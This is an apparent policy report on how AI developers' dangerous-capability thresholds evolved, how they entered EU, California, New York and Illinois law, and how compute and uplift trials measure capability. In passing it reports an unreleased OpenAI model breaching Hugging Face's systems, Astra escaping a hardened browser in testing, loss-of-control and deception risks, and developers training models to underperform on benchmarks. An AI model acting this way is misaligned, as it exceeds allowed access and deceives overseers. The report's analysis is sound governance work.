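Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. The first version, added in October 2024, covered systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0, in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant AI progress. The July change on constant progress produced the fifth wording in 21 months, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

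Anthropic has also changed its chemical and biological thresholds. The March 2025 version added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic amended the upper threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and by July it referred to a well-resourced team.

Companies have dropped their thresholds for some capabilities. Anthropic originally planned stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it decided that the abilities it had first described did not need ASL-3 protection. OpenAI split a similar category, "Model Autonomy", in April 2025. It kept self-improvement on its main list and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to its research list. It also moved nuclear and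 radiological capabilities there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which had not affected its decisions.

The first version of OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, and set the Critical level at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI has since removed the category, arguing in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive", because the need for a wider response does not relieve the company of its own part. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The companies therefore disagree about whether persuasion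 is a dangerous capability, as well as about where to set the threshold.

The consequences of reaching a threshold can also change while its wording stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks acceptably low. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security that can resist well-resourced attackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

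*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 revision, similarly concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. At the Critical level, OpenAI had not yet specified any adequate safeguards, and the framework called for a halt to further development until it did.

### When a company cannot rule a capability out

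Since October 2024, Anthropic has sought to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a capability threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. Doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold can therefore be enough to trigger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

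Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about the risks of misaligned models. It did part of that work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage.

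OpenAI moved from doubt to a firm classification of its model Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, though some work continued. Acting on an unconfirmed capability took substantial resources. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covered.

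In a separate event that added to the pressure, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level.

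On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the classification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that its new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

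The Critical level therefore sets a condition for further development and release, but does not cap what OpenAI may build. OpenAI has since argued for a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Between 7 August and 1 September, Astra was under stricter controls because OpenAI could not rule out that it had a dangerous ability. This precaution is reasonable, since OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it means the category includes both models that have the dangerous ability and models whose developers cannot show that they lack it. Better tests could therefore move a model out of the category without any change to the model. Requiring developers to show that a model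 is safe also gives them a reason to test thoroughly. If they had to act only on proof of danger, they might do better by not looking for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each make the final judgement about their own models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Toh and Jain consider it fast to let developers assign levels to their own models, but they note that this lacks independent verification and would have an outside body certify a model's level.

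## How did company definitions enter statutes and codes?

Very little company wording about dangerous capabilities has entered statutes. The definitions in the main state laws come mostly from earlier government and academic texts, and New York and Illinois copied California's almost word for word. Lawmakers did adopt the companies' practice of having a safety framework. California requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. New York and Illinois have passed the same requirement, and an EU code of practice contains a similar commitment. Each company still chooses its own capability thresholds.

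Similar lists of dangers don't prove that one text borrowed from another, because anyone worried about advanced AI in 2023 was likely to mention biological weapons and cyberattacks. A drafter's statement about sources or a long run of identical words is better evidence.

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models", a phrase that combines two older terms. "Dual-use" is a security term for technology with peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear power. "Foundation model" comes from a research centre at Stanford, according to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who traced the history of AI definitions in a 2026 collection for Aspen Digital. Stanford defines it as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to many tasks. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without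 human labels, for example by predicting the next word. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), uses the phrases "trained on broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision", which are too close to Stanford's wording to be a coincidence.

The order added a size threshold of "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also added three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

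Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, companies had to report models based only on the order's compute thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for biological models, 10^23, rather than on this definition. Whether a model had shown dangerous abilities therefore did not affect whether it had to be reported. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

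Companies had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Anthropic's first safety policy, published a month before the order, also covered models that could copy themselves. This similarity doesn't show that the policy influenced the order, but Lenhart and colleagues conclude that the order largely formalised testing and security reviews that companies were already doing.

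After the 2023 order was revoked in January 2025, Commerce Department proposals and official guidance continued to use its term "dual-use", and a 2025 export rule reused its figure of 10^26. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, are similar to those in the 2023 order.

### The EU code of practice

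The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking led the drafting over nine months, and providers commented on successive drafts. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years.

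Providers must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only manipulation has no counterpart in the executive order's examples. Company policies differed on it. OpenAI had dropped persuasion three months before the Code came out, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation two months after. The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced Google DeepMind, but doesn't prove that it did.

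Signatories to the Code write a Safety and Security Framework that divides risks into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires and justifies the level of risk they accept. The Code itself sets no number of deaths or amount of damage. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The design is much like that of a company safety framework, but the Code also requires the document to be "state-of-the-art" and stay that way. Every update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why.

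Companies also adopt wording from regulators. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, free for anyone to reuse. METR based it mainly on the Code's third draft, but also on its own survey of existing company policies. A developer that adapts the sample will therefore have definitions written partly by EU drafters and partly by its competitors.

### California's SB 53

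California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Parliament's 2023 definition had the same three parts in the same order, but EU negotiators later dropped it in favour of the term "general-purpose AI model".

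The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". Governor Newsom set up the working group, a panel of experts, after vetoing SB 1047. Lenhart and colleagues likewise trace the definition to the Stanford paper, and think the phrase about generality probably came from the EU's deliberations.

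SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in Executive Order 14110. The committee doesn't list the order among the bill's sources, so the phrase may have come from SB 1047, which used the same figure. SB 53 also counts the computing that a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later changes. It omits the order's minimum number of parameters and its lower threshold for biological models. Under the order, developers had to report a model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations, but they have no duties for such a model in California.

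The law's main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

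California's SB 53 covers the same three subjects as the executive order but changes each of them. The order covered models that helped non-experts with weapons. SB 53 instead covers expert-level help, whoever receives it. For cyberattacks, it replaces the order's criterion, the ability to find and exploit flaws, with an attack that the model carries out largely on its own. It also moves deception from the control risk to a separate list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

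The change to the cyber wording matters for the example company, whose model can find and exploit flaws in many kinds of software. That ability fits the order's definition. SB 53 classifies the model as a frontier model because its training used 2 × 10^26 operations, regardless of its ability to find flaws. If a criminal directed the model through each step of an attack, the attack would probably fall outside the cyber danger listed in SB 53, even if it caused $2 billion of damage.

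SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Company frameworks use similar baselines to count only the help a model adds. The committee's explanation cites the working group, not those frameworks. The group had advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk beyond that of earlier technology such as search engines.

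The bill moved away from company vocabulary as legislators amended it. They folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and renamed "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks". An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the harm as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The number of deaths later fell to 50. OpenAI's framework uses far higher figures than either version.

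### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally used its own definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that the agreed amendments were meant to bring the act closer to California's law. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

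The New York State Legislature's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one. Its definitions of foundation model, frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident repeat California's, apart from details such as writing "fifty" for 50. New York also copied several of the California legislature's findings, including that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It left out the examples in California's finding about catastrophic risks, which were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

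New York kept some differences from California's law. A large developer must describe its framework "in detail", a phrase missing from California's, and must file a disclosure statement with a new state office. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue. New York made that change to match California's definition.

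Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to theirs. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, required from 2028. Auditors must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not tie their pay to the result. California legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 the year before.

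The table compares the five texts as they stand in December 2026.

| Text | Covered models or developers | Listed dangers | Harm threshold | Wording compared with earlier texts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Large foundation models with dangerous abilities; reporting above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | Weapons help for non-experts; powerful cyber operations; evading human control by deception | "Serious risk", no number | Recurs: Stanford's "broad data" and "self-supervision" | Revoked January 2025 |
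| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None; the provider justifies its own | Recurs: the order's three subjects. Changed: manipulation added | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it are binding |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Expert-level weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading developer or user | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion damage | Recurs: the order's compute phrase. Changed: all three dangers. Vanished: "non-experts", parameter minimum, biological threshold | In force |
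| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Recurs: California's definitions. Vanished: New York's own $100 million training-cost test | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Recurs: California's definitions. Changed: audits added | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

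### How the wording travelled

Some of the same people worked on academic definitions, company policies and advice to government. The clearest case is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group's final report, published in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of the Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation model". Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, reviewed a draft of the report. Lawmakers could have come across the ideas through these connections, but this doesn't show that any one person supplied a particular phrase.

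The text of SB 53 is stronger evidence. Several of its findings repeat the report's key principles, one of them word for word. The report called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The corresponding finding in SB 53 is identical except that it omits third-party evaluations, which fits the removal of audits from the bill. Lawmakers also rejected some of the report's advice. It cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build risky models, but the bill included a $500 million revenue test. Business groups quoted the report's warning when they objected to that test.

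Lenhart and colleagues report that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after "substantive involvement", while OpenAI pushed back against its obligations. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The legislature made the same point in its finding about voluntary frameworks. These documents are good evidence that the framework requirement came from company practice. They do not show that Anthropic drafted the definition of catastrophic risk, and that definition looks little like Anthropic's own thresholds.

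States were under pressure to match each other's definitions. New York's governor would sign her state's bill only if it was aligned with California's law, and with identical definitions, developers don't have to classify the same model in three different ways. Copying had become so routine that another bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeated California's findings nearly verbatim.

A law can also accept another jurisdiction's rules without copying them. A separate Illinois bill would have treated a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Under SB 53, California can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then follow the federal rules instead.

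### A copied definition and a company's own rules

Copying a definition into a statute fixes its meaning for everyone the statute covers. A developer cannot change the statute's "more than 50 people" to "more than 500", and if a dispute reaches court, a judge decides what the words mean. A copied definition also does not change when its source does. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any updates to the definition of "frontier model" by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. If California's legislature then changes the definition, the other two states will keep the old one until they amend their own laws.

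SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including the thresholds it uses to identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law sets none of those thresholds, but it requires the developer to comply with the framework it has published, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

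Suppose a developer promises in its framework to strengthen security once a model can do the work of a trained virologist. If a model reaches that level and the developer does nothing, the developer has violated SB 53. If the developer expects that result and raises the threshold first, it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require the state to approve the change, or the new threshold to be as strict as the old one. Another company with an equally capable model might have different legal duties because it set the higher threshold from the start.

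Under SB 53, a developer's framework must address catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so the developer cannot leave out cyberattacks. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. It may, however, keep other safety policies outside the framework. For example, a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is legally binding under SB 53 only if it is also part of the framework Anthropic publishes under that law.

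There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the thresholds, since no legislature could have kept up with Anthropic's repeated rewording of its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic also argued in its letter that, without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety programmes. But SB 53 only partly prevents this, because a developer may weaken its framework if it does so publicly and gives a reason. Lenhart and colleagues add that companies may find it too easy to comply on paper without changing what they do if the required documents are vague or the state lacks the resources to enforce the law.

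The EU Code restricts framework changes more tightly. A signatory would break its commitment if its new framework fell behind the state of the art, even if it had documented the change properly. But the state of the art depends partly on what other developers do, so this standard isn't entirely independent of the industry either. Illinois's audits are narrower. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough.

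### The federal bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts), would set a single national standard. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the bill's duties vary with the developer's size, so its tiers are entity-based, like the revenue tier in the three state laws. The bill would require model cards (published descriptions of a model and its limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Most of these requirements closely resemble those in the state laws, and the audits resemble those in Illinois, but the similarity alone doesn't show where the bill's drafters found them.

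A federal definition could also change state law indirectly. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as the state law's purposes allow.

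## How can a capability be measured for a legal threshold?

To set its own capability threshold, a legislature would have to replace words like "significant" and "meaningful" with criteria an official could check. It could measure the computation used to train a model, as existing laws mostly do, or test what the model can do.

### Estimating training compute

Developers usually estimate training compute, C, from the number of parameters in the model, P, and the number of tokens it trains on, D. A token is a word or part of a word.

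C ≈ 6 × P × D

To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 used in California, New York and Illinois. The example resembles Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

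The formula suits "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its calculations, Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the example company would have needed about 52,000 chips running for 90 days to train its model.

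Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Deciding which computing to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The rule excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

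Suppose the example company distils its model into a smaller one. It uses 5 × 10^24 operations to generate the large model's answers and train the small model on them. The small model is at half the EU threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model at twenty times the threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still consider training compute the best measure available before release. It tracks capability and cost, and outsiders such as cloud companies could check it without seeing trade secrets. But Erben and colleagues find that its link with capability has weakened. They recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

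### What the count misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a proposal written during the AI Act negotiations, cites estimates that the computing a language model needs to reach a given performance halves every 5 to 13 months. At those rates, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^25 two years later. A model trained then with the same ability would not meet the US threshold, and might not meet the EU's.

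Developers also make models more capable after the main training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it barely changes the training total. Software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task adds nothing to it.

The count also excludes the computing a model uses when it runs, for example to reason at length or make many attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks and found that they did better the more text they could generate. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

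*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds the weighted logarithms of training and run-time compute. If the weights were equal, a tenfold increase in run-time compute would offset a tenfold cut in training compute. But a regulator could not calculate this measure before release, because customers partly decide how long a model runs.

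Training compute can also overstate ability. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not show it to be much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with more than 10^25 operations and another 22 that might have been. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider can therefore be unsure whether a model is above a threshold, even when the developer knows.

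Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of "notable" models above 10^26. Models can be notable because, for example, they are highly cited or advance the state of the art. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the number of models above each threshold. It also considers a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far.

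| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33 identified, 22 uncertain | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI |
| A tenth of the largest run | Each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 new models | Kumar and Manning |

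These forecasts date from spring 2025 and count models differently, so they are only a rough guide. In its main scenario, Epoch AI expected the compute of the largest training run to grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest run would be ten times too low after about 18 months.

The relative threshold covers a steadier number of models and comes close to what Erben and colleagues recommend. But a developer would have to know the size of its competitors' largest training run, which they may keep secret.

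### Testing the model itself

Two of the three main ways to test for dangerous capabilities are benchmarks and expert red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks questions about laboratory work with viruses. Benchmarks are cheap to run and give every model the same kind of score. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous. Success shows that the model has the ability, as when OpenAI's specialists got Astra to break out of a well-protected browser, but failure may only mean that the specialists didn't find the right approach.

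A controlled uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with similar people who don't. It comes closest to measuring what company thresholds describe, since most of them concern how much a model helps somebody. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term for such studies, because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity to estimate, or the direction of the effect. A statute that required developers to measure "uplift" would need to specify all three.

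### A trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A random group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

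The participants attempted five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

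This result does not rule out that the models helped. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

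Other results were more favourable to the models. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

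Suppose a law covered any model that doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial's range includes values both above and below 2, so these models would fall outside the law if the regulator had to prove that they exceeded the threshold, but inside it if the developer had to prove that they were below it. A legal threshold for uplift therefore has to specify the amount of uplift, who bears the burden of proof, and how certain the evidence must be.

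Measuring a capability also requires a baseline. The control group used the internet in 2025 without language models, so its tools were closer to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools than to what most people had in 2025.

Trials can be quicker if participants work only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 biology novices to answer benchmark questions or do coding tasks. But such a trial can't test whether people can do the work by hand. That ability mattered in Hong and colleagues' study, where both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

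### A trial in cyber operations

AISI commissioned a similar trial from RAND, a research institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 157 participants a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Three of the challenges were complete attacks made up of several linked steps.

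AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for more technical participants, but such estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this result was not significant either.

The trial's results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026, because newer models could do more. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Using models available in April, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and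 they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The second study had no human participants or control group, so it was not an uplift trial. But a regulator who classified models in January based on the first study would have had them in the wrong category by April, because the models had improved and the software around them now let them act on their own. In the trial, participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves.

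### Why test results mislead

A test can understate a model's ability if the evaluators do not bring out its best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and everyone had only four hours of training in using the models. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, so its result is a fair measure of the product as sold, but not of what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act classify a model regardless of its safeguards, so a test used for classification under them should remove the safeguards first.

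Tests can also overstate danger by being easier than the real task. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and models lose no points for setting off alarms. The attack starts with the intruder already inside the network. In biology, Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Good scores on written tests may be weak evidence that a model can help novices, who might not ask the right questions or notice a wrong answer.

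The two errors do not cancel out exactly. A test with weak elicitation and no defenders could overstate or understate a capability, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

Another problem is saturation, when the leading models all get nearly full marks. A saturated test can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not how far beyond it the model is. If a law's threshold were 80% on such a test, every leading model would be in the category, and raising the threshold to 100% would make little difference. A test that every model fails is equally unhelpful for setting a threshold. Within months, models went from failing RAND's harder challenges to getting nearly full marks on them, so the challenges were useful for this purpose only briefly, if at all.

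AISI has had the same difficulty. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps models completed in its 32-step simulated attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In later tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed AISI's other simulation, which no model had done before. AISI notes that it had already tested an earlier version of the same model, so an evaluation can go out of date without a new product release.

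Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to cyber tests. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

### What a legal measure needs

A good research measure may be a poor legal one, because people subject to a law need notice, meaning that they can find out in advance whether it applies to them. A compute threshold gives developers that notice, but a capability threshold often doesn't, because they may discover what a model can do only after training or even release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

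The measure should also be repeatable, so that two competent evaluators put the same model in the same category. For a capability test, they would need to use the same tasks, model version, tools, number of attempts and token limit. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) identifies a shortage of open, reproducible networks for cyber tests and offers a set of its own. Uplift trials are harder to repeat. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that getting ethical approval, running the experiments and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and describes a truly representative group of participants as probably impossible.

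Developers have an incentive to game any measure that triggers burdensome duties. They can stay below a compute threshold by distilling a larger model or using more computing at run time. Under a benchmark, they could train a model to do badly on the relevant questions, as Bas warned. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, and the US government has gone further and made its threshold for cyber capability classified. But secrecy gives developers less notice of whether the rules apply to them, because they can't check their models against a test they haven't seen.

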